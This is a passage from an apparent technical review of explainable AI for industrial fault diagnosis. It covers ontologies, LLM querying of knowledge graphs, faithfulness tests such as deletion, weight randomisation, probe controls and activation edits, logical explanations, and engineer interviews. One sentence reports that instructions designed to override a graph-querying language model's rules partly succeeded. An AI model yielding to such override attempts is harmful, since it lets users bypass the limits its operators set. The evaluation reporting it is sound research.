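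The quick annotation at Bosch depended on an ontology that took much longer to build. The core ontology has 95 classes, 192 properties and 1,170 axioms, and Bosch experts agreed on its terms in a series of workshops. Zhou and colleagues call the early phase "onerous, time-consuming and cognitively demanding", though the work became easier once they had a core model and templates. They created 30 templates for extending the ontology.

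Xhani and colleagues estimate that someone experienced in both machine learning and ontologies needs about two days to apply their vocabulary to one case. Few people have both skills, and the user has to enter every instance by hand. At that rate, a plant with 50 models would need about 100 working days to describe them all, and more whenever it retrained them, unless software filled in the entries.

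Knowledge about faults is harder to collect because much of it exists only in people's heads. *On A Semantic Model and Knowledge Graph Based Approach to Enable Transparency* (Bischof, Filtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph being built for high-pressure die-casting, in which a machine forces molten metal into a mould. The team, from Siemens and the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, interviewed experts and held workshops to trace each defect to its known causes. The experts also defined measurements that detect each defect and countermeasures against it. The team could not interpret existing documents without an expert's explanation. Older machines without standard data interfaces added to the work.

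One part of the graph describes processes, possible failures and countermeasures, and the other records actual castings, measurements and repairs. An engineer can in principle trace a recommended countermeasure back through the defect and the measurement to the sensor, but a single wrong identifier can break these links. In the printed example, the listed measurement is number 123, but the defect refers to measurement 456, which the example doesn't contain. A SHACL check could catch a missing record like this one.

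In this system, a measurement that meets the experts' conditions triggers the defect report, so tracing the report back reveals the real reason for it. If a neural network triggered the report, the trace would end at "the network output 0.60". Bischof and colleagues describe ongoing work and have not yet evaluated it in production.

Even with a good vocabulary, the records still have gaps. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes models that simulate forces between atoms, lets users ask which methods share a component. But researchers often don't report how they trained a model, so many entries have only a placeholder where the training algorithm should be.

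### A language model that searches the graph

In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) let users query a knowledge graph in plain language, which is useful because most engineers will not write SPARQL queries. Their test case is a robot that puts screws into holes at various angles. Four models (a logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network) use the shape of the screw and attributes of the robot arm to predict whether a placement will succeed. The graph extends ML-Schema with explanations such as Shapley values, and covers the tasks and the hardware.

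A language model searches the graph in three steps. It first receives the list of classes and selects the relevant ones, such as Dataset. It then selects specific entries as starting points. Finally, it requests connected entries, using each result to choose the next request, until it signals that it has enough information or the software finds nothing new. When asked which tasks a certain dataset influences, the system went from the dataset to the models trained on it and from there to the task, and correctly answered "ScrewPlacement". Bayer and colleagues chose this step-by-step search because language models can make errors when writing SPARQL queries.

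Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, structure and appropriate length. Each person rated eight answers for the role of a developer and eight for the role of a worker. Ratings were generally middling to high. They varied more for the worker role, where some participants found unexplained technical terms confusing. Among the four criteria, ratings varied most for length. Participants wanted a short summary first and the details afterwards.

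Bayer and colleagues had verified the answers beforehand so that participants would judge only the presentation. The ratings therefore do not measure whether the explanations are correct. AI professionals rated the answers meant for workers, so those ratings are weak evidence of how workers on a shop floor would rate them. The study also reports no comparison with a SHAP chart or with a language model without the graph, so it can't show how much the graph helped.

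A separate set of 24 questions tested where the system fails. It handled questions that combined several tasks, models and datasets well when the graph contained the necessary facts, and it corrected most false premises. It often offered guidance for actions it couldn't carry out. Some instructions designed to override its rules partly succeeded. Bayer and colleagues describe these results in words and don't give failure rates by question type.

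The most instructive failure is the system's answer to "What task is easier?" A good answer would have been a request to clarify "easier" or a comparison of how well the models performed. The system instead chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking. The language model inferred from this that picking didn't need advanced modelling. Every entry it had retrieved was correct, but the graph would look the same if nobody had built a model for picking yet, or if someone had built one and not entered it. A reasoner that follows OWL's open-world assumption would treat the existence of such models as unknown.

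The same mistake could be costly on P101. If the graph contains no inspection report for B2, a language model might tell the engineer that B2 has no history of damage.

Bayer and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with a newer model. A newer model might well respond with a question about what "easier" means, but its answers would still depend on what the plant had entered in the graph.

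### How well newer models put scores into words

Researchers have at least tested newer models on the last step, turning stored results into sentences. Chen and colleagues gave language models not a graph but a structured record for each cut, with the predicted wear, the network's confidence, scores and trends for five features, and a recommended action. A script then compared every number and statement in each generated report with the record.

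The quality of the reports depended heavily on the data and prompt the model received. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received only the predicted wear and the confidence, 228 of its 349 readable reports made unsupported claims about features or trends. With the full record but a minimal prompt, 126 of 552 reports passed the checks for correct numbers, consistent statements and completeness. A detailed prompt, which also stated in words what each score and trend meant, raised this to 550. With the same prompt, 543 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reports and 551 of Qwen3.8-Max's passed. Eleven of the three models' twelve failures with this prompt were timeouts or unreadable outputs, and the other was a wrong number.

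Retelling the scores is therefore a nearly solved problem when software works out the facts in advance and the language model only phrases them. It is less reliable when the model interprets the scores itself. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, show a generated text about a student that gave one feature the wrong value, reversed the sign of another and swapped two in the ranking. In their system, one language model extracts these details from the text, ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the text revises it. After three rounds, the best set-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 90% fewer texts with errors. The text is checked only against the SHAP table, so if the table misrepresents the network, a text can pass with a perfect score and still describe the network wrongly.

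Van den Bulck and colleagues identify one source of such errors. They had five language models explain unfavourable decisions in lending, education and employment, and found that certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. The same could happen in a plant if P101's motor current were unusually high but had a score of −0.05. A language model that had learned from maintenance manuals that high current is a bad sign might write that it supported the fault. A more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy between social groups, which suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve.

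A plant may not need a language model for this step. Chen and colleagues asked three machining engineers, each with over ten years of experience, to rate reports on 100 cuts without knowing how each report was produced. The basic template listed the five features one by one. The enhanced template grouped them by whether they supported the prediction, summarised the trends and matched its wording to the urgency.

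| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicates what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in a replacement decision | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The enhanced template achieved 59–77% of the language model's improvement over the basic template. Its fixed rules take under a hundredth of a second to run, while the language model takes ten seconds. The engineers did not know the true wear, so their higher confidence doesn't mean they would have made better decisions.

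The language model's report can be accurate even when the diagnosis it explains is wrong. For one record from a second milling dataset, the classifier (here a random forest) predicted severe wear although the measured wear was in the normal range. All the top features supported the wrong prediction, and the report described them accurately. A separate rule, which requests a manual check when the classifier's confidence is below 0.85, protected the operator. On this dataset, the rule flagged 45 of 146 predictions, including 24 of the 25 errors.

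## Testing whether an explanation matches the computation

Swapping the oil temperature showed what P101's first network relied on, but the engineer had to suspect that input first. Researchers have more systematic tests, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold for machine data.

### Removing the inputs with the highest scores

In a deletion test, an explanation method scores every reading in a recording. The engineer replaces the highest-scoring readings with a neutral value and runs the network again. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot. An insertion test starts from a recording of only neutral values and restores the highest-scoring readings first, which should quickly bring back the original output.

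Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Do RUL explanations hold up?*, 2026) ran both tests on networks that predict remaining useful life from C-MAPSS, an older NASA dataset of simulated jet engines. Occlusion, one of the explanation methods they tested, sets three time steps of one sensor to zero and records how far the estimate drops. Another, Integrated Gradients, moves from an all-zero input to the real recording in small steps and adds up each reading's effect on the output along the way. They also tested attention weights, which determine how much a transformer network draws on each time step.

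| Method | Change in RUL after deleting the top 20% | Distance from original RUL after inserting only the top 20% | Rank correlation after adding noise | Rank correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | – |

Attention did worst in both tests, but its weights came from a transformer, while the other scores came from an LSTM, whose estimates may change more when readings are missing. Attention also could not distinguish between sensors, because it gave them all the same score at a given time step. Occlusion had an advantage because it computes its scores by setting readings to zero, as the test does. On two harder versions of the dataset, with six operating conditions, deleting the 20% of readings that occlusion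 scored highest moved the estimate by 61 and 52 cycles, against 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much the estimate changes when a random 20% of the readings are deleted. A 35-cycle change would be impressive if random deletion moved the estimate by 5 cycles, but not if it moved it by 30.

The last two columns of the table show that all three rankings barely changed when noise was added, but changed much more when the network was retrained from a different random start. Stability under noise is not a sign of faithfulness, since even the ranking that did badly on deletion was stable. The changes after retraining could mean the scores are unreliable, but the two networks may also have learned to use different sensors, in which case a faithful method should give different scores.

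The result of a deletion test also depends on the neutral value that replaces the deleted readings, just as Shapley values depend on the reference recordings. C-MAPSS studies usually rescale each sensor so that zero is its average in the training data, so deleting an average reading by setting it to zero changes nothing. Deletion can also create recordings that no machine produces, such as a vibration that stops for a hundredth of a second.

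*On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) gives a sense of how much the neutral value matters. The study used 256 recordings and eight measures to score five attribution methods on a network trained on N-CMAPSS, the turbofan dataset from the concept bottleneck study. Its selectivity measure is a deletion test where higher scores are better. Its stability measure is high if similar recordings get similar explanations. LIME fits a simple surrogate around one recording, saliency uses the gradient of the output, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at an inner layer.

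| Method and replacement value | Selectivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, zeros | 0.835 | 0.554 |
| SHAP, zeros | 0.800 | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.741 | 0.653 |
| SHAP, average of the segment | 0.582 | 0.033 |
| LIME, average of the segment | 0.573 | 0.130 |
| Saliency | 0.450 | 0.055 |

LIME scores better than Grad-CAM on selectivity when input values are replaced with zeros, but worse when they are replaced with segment averages, so a supplier could rank either method first by choosing the replacement value.

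Solís-Martín and colleagues prefer Grad-CAM because it had the highest value on five of the eight measures, but only one of the five, stability, clearly favours it. On two others, Grad-CAM tied with several other methods. The remaining two are coherence and the variation in coherence. Coherence measures how much the prediction error changes after the unimportant readings are removed, so a low value would seem better.

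### How often attribution methods disagree

Neither engine study reports how often two methods rank the same readings highest. The best-known figures come from other kinds of data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

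Two explanation methods can lead to different repairs when the correlation between their feature rankings is 0.4. Suppose one method ranks P101's features as bearing-band energy, kurtosis, motor current and oil temperature, and another ranks them as kurtosis, motor current, bearing-band energy and oil temperature. Their rank correlation is 0.4, and bearing-band energy is first in one list and third in the other.

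Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that many methods compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. An engineer should first check that both methods explain the same output, group the readings in the same way and use the same reference values. If they still disagree, at least one may be misleading.

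*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that attribution maps have no theoretical reference value, so vibration analysts typically inspect them by eye. They can check whether the highlighted bands coincide with known fault frequencies, but this shows only whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it matches the model's computation.

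### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the recording. The engineer replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps can be independent of the model, but did not run this test on their own maps.

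A method that only highlighted the tallest peaks in a recording would mark the impacts from a worn outer race on P101, and a vibration analyst would approve. Testing it on a network with random weights would show that its explanations don't depend on what the network has learned, because it would mark the same impacts.

A test that changes only the recording could miss this. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in light aircraft, averages the scores of four attribution methods over 30 correctly classified recordings per fault. It then adds noise that destroys the fault features and checks whether the scores spread over more sensors and time steps. The peak highlighter would pass this check without using the network, because noise hides the peaks and scatters the highlights.

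The randomisation test also applies to explanations in ontology terms. The justifications for the train classifiers would fail it, because they stay the same when the later weights are scrambled. Sentences from a knowledge graph can fail it in the same way. If a screen builds its text from the predicted label and a scrambled network happens to output "bearing fault" again, the screen will still show when someone last greased B2.

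In a concept bottleneck model, the engineer can randomise the concept layer and retrain only the last layer. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe earlier findings that a large concept layer can have random weights and still allow high accuracy. P101's two-unit network shows why. Its score for "bearing fault" is 0.08·u₁ + 2.14·u₂ + c, where u₁ follows the 90 hertz peak and u₂ the oil temperature. Now add a layer with two arbitrary mixtures and give them names:

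```
"worn outer race"     = u₁ + u₂
"misaligned coupling" = u₁ − u₂
score = 1.11 · "worn outer race" − 1.03 · "misaligned coupling" + c
```

The new formula gives exactly the same score as the old one, so accuracy is unchanged even though both concept names are meaningless. If a random concept layer does as well as the trained one, accuracy is not evidence that the concepts match their names. A narrow layer is harder to bypass. For example, the strictest turbofan model passed on only four yes-or-no values, and random weights would have lost most of the information.

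Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Reversing the sign of every correct attribution score would make them all wrong, but they would still pass because they would still change with the model's weights.

### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe may learn a concept that the network itself does not represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels for comparison. They define the difference as selectivity:

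selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

If the probe reaches 0.95 on real labels and 0.90 on arbitrary ones, its selectivity is 0.05. The 0.95 is then weak evidence that the network represents wear, because the probe can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it can detect wear.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. The random tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

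| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the linear probe gives much better evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a network stores information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

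Sensor recordings contain no recurring words, so engineers need another way to assign arbitrary labels. One option is to toss a coin for each pump, give all its recordings the resulting label, then train the probe on some recordings and test it on others from the same pumps. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise individual pumps. It could then predict the real labels in the same way, since a worn bearing usually contributes many recordings from one pump. In that case, the engineer should retrain the probe on the real labels and test it on pumps excluded from training.

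*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that suits plant data even better. Its probes predict whether an internal state of a language model leads to success on a task. Success is more common at some positions in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting only the state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average gain was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

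For P101, the engineer would shuffle labels within each season. Suppose the archive has 50 summer recordings, 48 of them with worn races, and 50 winter recordings, 48 of them with healthy races. A probe that uses only the oil temperature is right 96% of the time. Shuffling doesn't change the number of worn races in each season, so the probe is still right 96% of the time and its selectivity is zero. A perfect probe for wear would reach 100% on the real labels, but its control could still reach 96% by using the temperature. Its selectivity would then be only 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 recordings. A control task can show that an archive is too unbalanced to separate wear from temperature, but the plant then needs other recordings to separate them.

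Linguists have criticised the method on other grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has one label in a control task, so the best control model simply memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's flexibility. Selectivity is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, though high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property.

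### Synthetic data with known causes

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by defining the fault rules themselves. They generate signals in which, for example, extra power in one frequency band always indicates a bearing fault, train a network on them, and check whether the explanation highlights that band. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), which proposes a faster approximation of Shapley values for fault diagnosis, starts with simulated signals like these. It then uses the Case Western bearing recordings, where researchers first have to identify the fault characteristics of each class. On those recordings, two simpler methods, which mask or scale parts of the signal, did poorly on healthy bearings and ball faults when they used the envelope spectrum.

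The researcher knows what causes the label, but not necessarily what the network uses, which also limited CENDRe's benchmark.

A plant could build a better test by deliberately training a network to use a shortcut. It would train the network on archives in which every bearing fault coincides with warm oil, then swap oil temperatures between recordings to confirm that the network relies on them. To pass, an explanation method would have to rank oil temperature among the most important inputs. Passing wouldn't prove that the method works on other networks, but failing would be a good reason not to use it to look for unknown shortcuts.

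### Changing a concept inside the network

The most direct test of a mapping network is to edit the activations it reads and watch the original network's output. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a procedure for doing this with any trained network. They first train a probe q that predicts concepts from the activations z. They then look for new activations z′ that minimise

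λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where c′ is the concept value the user wants, L is the probe's error with respect to that value, d is the distance from the original activations, and λ sets the balance between the two. This finds a small edit that makes the probe report the new concept. Finally, the rest of the network computes its output from z′.

Suppose the probe for "worn outer race" on P101 reads only u₁. Removing the wear then lowers u₁ from 1 to 0, but it lowers the output for "bearing fault" only from 0.60 to 0.58.

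The result depends on the quality of the probe. A probe the engineer trained on the old archive may compute u₁ + u₂. The smallest edit that removes the supposed wear then lowers both units. If both fall to 0, the output drops to 0.14, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the network depends on the race.

An edit also needs a control, because large changes to a network's activations will often change its output whatever they represent. In their concept bottleneck model for images, Shi and colleagues raised the values of all concepts labelled as present in a picture and measured classification accuracy. For the control, they permuted the concept labels so that the names no longer matched the values being edited, while keeping the number of edits per picture and the overall frequency of each concept the same.

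| Dataset | Accuracy without edits | With the correct concepts | With permuted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB (bird species) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

This is good evidence that the concept names are attached to the right values, since the same number of wrong edits didn't help on ImageNet and badly hurt performance on CUB. The gains in accuracy are less convincing. An object detector labeled the training pictures by searching each one only for concepts associated with its correct class. If the test labels were made the same way, every correct edit also gave the model information about the correct class.

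*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an older experiment with a similar control. Editing a whole vector of activations linked to a concept raised confidence in the right class by about 20%, while changing a single unit or making the comparison edits had almost no effect. If an engineer switches off one unit and sees no effect, the network may still use the concept.

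### Why deleting a direction may not delete the concept

Many researchers try to remove a concept by deleting the direction that a probe found for it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the concept often remains in the activations, although *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes this method as eliminating it. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it was as accurate as the first. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one network, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

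A network can store the same information twice. If one unit in P101's network followed the 90 hertz peak and another followed its multiple at 180 hertz, both would indicate a worn race. Suppose an engineer deleted the first unit. If the output depended on the second, it wouldn't change, and the engineer might conclude that the network doesn't use information about wear. If the output depended on the first, it would change even though the second unit still held information about the wear.

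Jiang therefore deletes one direction after another until no linear probe can do better than guessing, and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The networks track simple states, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. Erasing the state this way lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained language models by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random deletions lowered it by less than 0.03. The information had looked irrelevant in some of the single-direction tests. Because the method uses linear probes, it could leave behind information in a more complicated form.

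On plant data, full erasure creates the opposite problem. After the engineer deletes u₁, a probe trained on the old archive can still predict wear from the oil temperature in u₂. The procedure therefore deletes u₂ as well, the fault score drops sharply, and wear appears essential to a network that barely uses it. To avoid this, the engineer needs to train the probe on recordings in which wear and temperature vary independently.

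The size of an edit also matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to follow a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases. Random edits of equal rank (the same number of directions) had this effect in about 2%. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. So the edit altered a value that later steps used, rather than merely pushing the model towards a particular answer.

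Edits that steer a model towards a task, such as translating into Spanish, gave different results. In two experiments, the edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs in the activations. Edits of normal size had little effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit can produce the expected output without reproducing the network's usual computation.

An engineer could easily make the same mistake on P101. A badly worn race brings u₁ to 1. If the engineer sets u₁ to 30, the fault score rises by 2.40, more than warm oil adds, so wear looks like the main cause. Edits should stay within the range that real recordings produce.

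Researchers have tried interventions of this kind on time series models, but not with data from working machines. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) uses synthetic signals to find directions for concepts such as a trend or a regular oscillation, then adds these directions to the activations to steer a model's forecast. Engineers could do the same with simulated bearing impacts. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) removed single features from a forecasting model in 392 experiments, and the forecast got worse every time. That result alone is weak evidence, because almost any damage can make a forecast worse. The large differences between features are more informative. In one layer, removing the most important feature did about 28 times as much harm as removing the median one.

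### Explanations with a logical guarantee

These tests all examine a sample of recordings or edits, while logical methods, such as Papi's check of ontology queries, cover every possible input. They look for an abductive explanation, which is a set of input values that guarantees the network's label whatever values the other inputs take within their allowed ranges. The set must be minimal, so removing any value from it would lose the guarantee.

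*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm. It starts with all inputs fixed at their current values and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver searches for an allowed set of input values that matches the remaining fixed values but gets a different label. If one exists, the algorithm fixes the newly freed input again; otherwise, that input stays free.

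Suppose an alarm fires when at least two of three sensors are on. Sensor 1 switches on when the oil is above 80 °C, sensor 2 when the same oil is above 60 °C, and sensor 3 when the vibration is high. Today's readings are (1, 1, 0), so the alarm fires. An ontology could add the axiom that whenever sensor 1 is on, sensor 2 is on too.

| Sensor to free | Without the axiom | With the axiom |
|---|---|---|
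| 3 | (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both fire, so free it | The same |
| 2 | (1,0,0) doesn't fire, so keep it | The axiom rules out (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), and the rest fire, so free it |
| 1 | (0,1,0) doesn't fire, so keep it | (0,0,0) doesn't fire, so keep it |
| Result | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensor 1 |

The second explanation is shorter because the ontology supplies the missing part, and it is correct as long as the axiom is true. But suppose the wire to sensor 2 breaks and the sensor stays off while the oil is at 85 °C. The readings are now (1, 0, 0) and the alarm stays silent, even though sensor 1 was enough according to the explanation. The proof is logically valid, but it covers only inputs that obey the axiom, and the broken wire produced one that doesn't.

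*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, includes a partial safeguard in its general definition. An explanation must be consistent with the formulas that describe the network and its permitted inputs, and ontology axioms would be added to these formulas. This requirement would expose an axiom that contradicts today's readings, such as "whenever sensor 1 is on, sensor 3 is on", but not the axiom about sensors 1 and 2, because today's readings (1, 1, 0) satisfy it. The monitoring software would have to check every new set of readings against the axioms and withdraw the explanation if the readings violate one.

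For P101's two-unit network, a logical explanation could reveal the shortcut even if no one suspected it. Let u₁ and u₂ each range from 0 to 1. With warm oil, the output for "bearing fault" stays between 0.58 and 0.60 whatever the vibration, so the network always predicts this label, and the oil temperature alone is a guaranteed explanation.

A false axiom could hide the shortcut again. Based on the plant's records, someone might add the axiom that a worn outer race always heats the oil. The algorithm then never checks the case of a worn race in cold oil. If it tries to free the oil temperature first, it succeeds and returns "worn outer race" as the reason for the alarm. The engineer now has a proof of the plausible explanation. But on the next cold morning with a worn race, the output for "bearing fault" falls to 0.15 and the label changes to "healthy".

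Even with true axioms, one label can have several explanations. If all three sensors are on, any two of them are enough to explain the label, and the order in which the algorithm considers them determines which pair it returns. A guarantee also covers only which labels go with which inputs, so two networks that give the same label for every input have the same logical explanations, even if they compute the label in different ways.

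Explanations that fix exact values are awkward for sensor data, because a rule that holds when the bearing-band energy is exactly 4.213 may never apply again. Kolárik and colleagues describe broader explanations that use ranges or combinations of inputs. Their example is a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4, given the sample (1, 1, 3). The basic explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. A broader one allows x₁ from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4, and an even broader one is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Kolárik and colleagues note that these general formulas reveal more about the network but are harder to read.

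### Network sizes and running times

The solver must account for every combination of units being on or off, so the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. Gomes and colleagues reduce it by first calculating a rough range for each unit. Suppose that after one input is freed, the score for the current label must lie between 1.1 and 1.7 and the only other score between 0.4 and 1.0. The ranges don't overlap, so the label can't change and the solver isn't needed. If they do overlap, the solver runs with the narrower ranges, which usually speeds it up.

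These are the average times per explanation on a laptop, calculated from the reported totals:

| Dataset | Inputs | Network | Earlier method | With calculated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 6 layers of 8 units | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 units | 7.7 s | 2.8 s |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 units | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| MNIST (digit images) | 784 | 6 layers of 8 units | 459 s | 126 s |

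The new method is slower on some small networks, where calculating the ranges takes more time than it saves. In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) achieved a smaller gain by translating the network into fewer constraints, which cut the total time by up to 16% on networks with two layers and tens of units.

These networks are tiny by industrial standards. The one for MNIST has fewer than 7,000 adjustable numbers, while the turbofan network that Solís-Martín and colleagues tested has about 1.5 million. The number of inputs is another obstacle. The MNIST explanations took about 0.16 seconds per input. At that rate, P101's 20,001 inputs would take 53 minutes, but a new recording arrives every minute. The actual time would probably be much longer, since a network for raw vibration would also need more units.

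Kolárik and colleagues describe faster search algorithms that could help. These free whole groups of inputs at once, so the number of checks depends mainly on the size of the explanation. If an explanation for P101 contained 100 of the 20,001 inputs, such a search would need on the order of 1,400 checks. For now, the practical choice is a small network with a few computed features. P101's newer network has only four inputs, and a version with a few dozen units should be small enough to check easily.

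### Matching the tests to the explanations

No single test covers every kind of semantic explanation.

| Explanation | Tests that apply | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate rules in ontology terms | Fidelity on new recordings, overall and for each rule; swapping an input that a rule mentions; logical proof if the network is small | The network may reach the same labels by another route |
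| Mapping networks and their justifications | Control tasks; editing the concept in the activations, with random edits for comparison; scrambling the later weights | The probe may read a correlated property, such as oil temperature |
| Concept activation vectors | New sets of comparison recordings; edits of realistic size; random directions for comparison | The direction may mix several concepts |
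| Named patterns and units | Synthetic data with planted causes; removing the pattern from the recording; switching off groups of units, with random groups for comparison | The pattern may matter but have the wrong name |
| Concept bottleneck models | Correcting concepts, with permuted concepts for comparison; a random concept layer; checks for leakage | The encoder may compute the concept from a shortcut |
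| Attribution scores linked to a knowledge graph | Deletion and insertion, with random deletion for comparison; randomised weights; several reference values | The graph may link a correct score to the wrong part |
| Logical explanations with ontology axioms | Checking the proof; checking every axiom against new recordings | An axiom may fail on a recording that nobody has seen yet |

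## What engineers ask for and what explanations change in their work

An explanation can pass every relevant test of faithfulness and still not help its reader. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. He notes that automated scores for a map's fidelity typically don't match the results of studies in which people use the map. To find out what helps engineers, researchers have to ask them and then measure what they do.

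### Interviews at Infineon and Siemens

Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon for their May 2026 paper, *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*. Mević is also affiliated with Infineon. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each and covered virtual metrology, in which a model predicts a product property such as film thickness from sensor data so that the plant can skip the physical measurement. Two of the engineers run daily production processes, and the other two develop new ones.

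All four wanted to know how such a system reaches its results, especially after an error. But many of their conditions for trusting it had little to do with explanation. They asked for external validation, defined limits and an alert when the system needs checking again. One would first run it in parallel with the current procedures and compare the results. The more specific requests differed by role:

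| Request | Role | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Where should I look for the error? | Process engineer | A diagnosis linked to the right part |
| Are the inputs within their limits? | Process engineer | Sensor readings, and limits stored in a knowledge graph |
| Does the system know about maintenance, a new recipe or a new product? | Process engineer | Plant records, and a check that the model receives them |
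| How confident is the prediction, and is there enough data behind it? | Development engineer | A calibrated output and records of the training data |
| How does the algorithm work? | Development engineer | Documentation |
| What happens if I change these parameters? | Development engineer | A trial on the machine, or a process model that trials have confirmed |

Plant staff could answer most of these questions without examining the network's activations. They can use the network to answer the last one, but only by calculating how its prediction would change. If chamber pressure and film thickness were only correlated in past production, changing the pressure may not change the thickness.

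Mević and Krivić see a mismatch between these needs and current methods, partly because none of the interviewees asked for attribution scores. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the engineers hardly used AI in their daily work and the interview questions didn't include a sample explanation to react to. The study also had only two people in each role, so differences between roles can't be separated from differences between individuals. Mević and Krivić call the findings exploratory.

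Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) draws on 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Siemens sells industrial AI, 21 of the interviewees came from the company, and the white paper ends by promoting its products. The interviewees included 11 data scientists and eight managers but only two service technicians and one domain expert, so the paper contains little first-hand evidence about maintenance work.

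According to the white paper, service technicians care about how certain a system is, what caused an alarm and whether they can look into the details. Developers use explanations mostly for debugging and testing. Although the paper is meant to promote explainable AI, it reports that some data scientists saw little use in explanations and preferred to look only at performance figures. It also criticizes most methods for producing explanations in the language of AI experts, which somebody then has to translate for everyone else. This is the best argument in the interviews for using an ontology, although Siemens did not test whether a translation helps. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance*, a 2025 review, concludes that explanations have to fit the workflows and cognitive needs of maintenance staff.

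### Four uses and what each requires

Some of these requests concern the model and others the plant. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* draws the same line between its own research projects. Two of them help people understand an algorithm by highlighting the image areas it used. Another helps operators understand a production process through diagrams of causes and effects drawn up by experts. For P101, the distinction leads to different requirements for different jobs:

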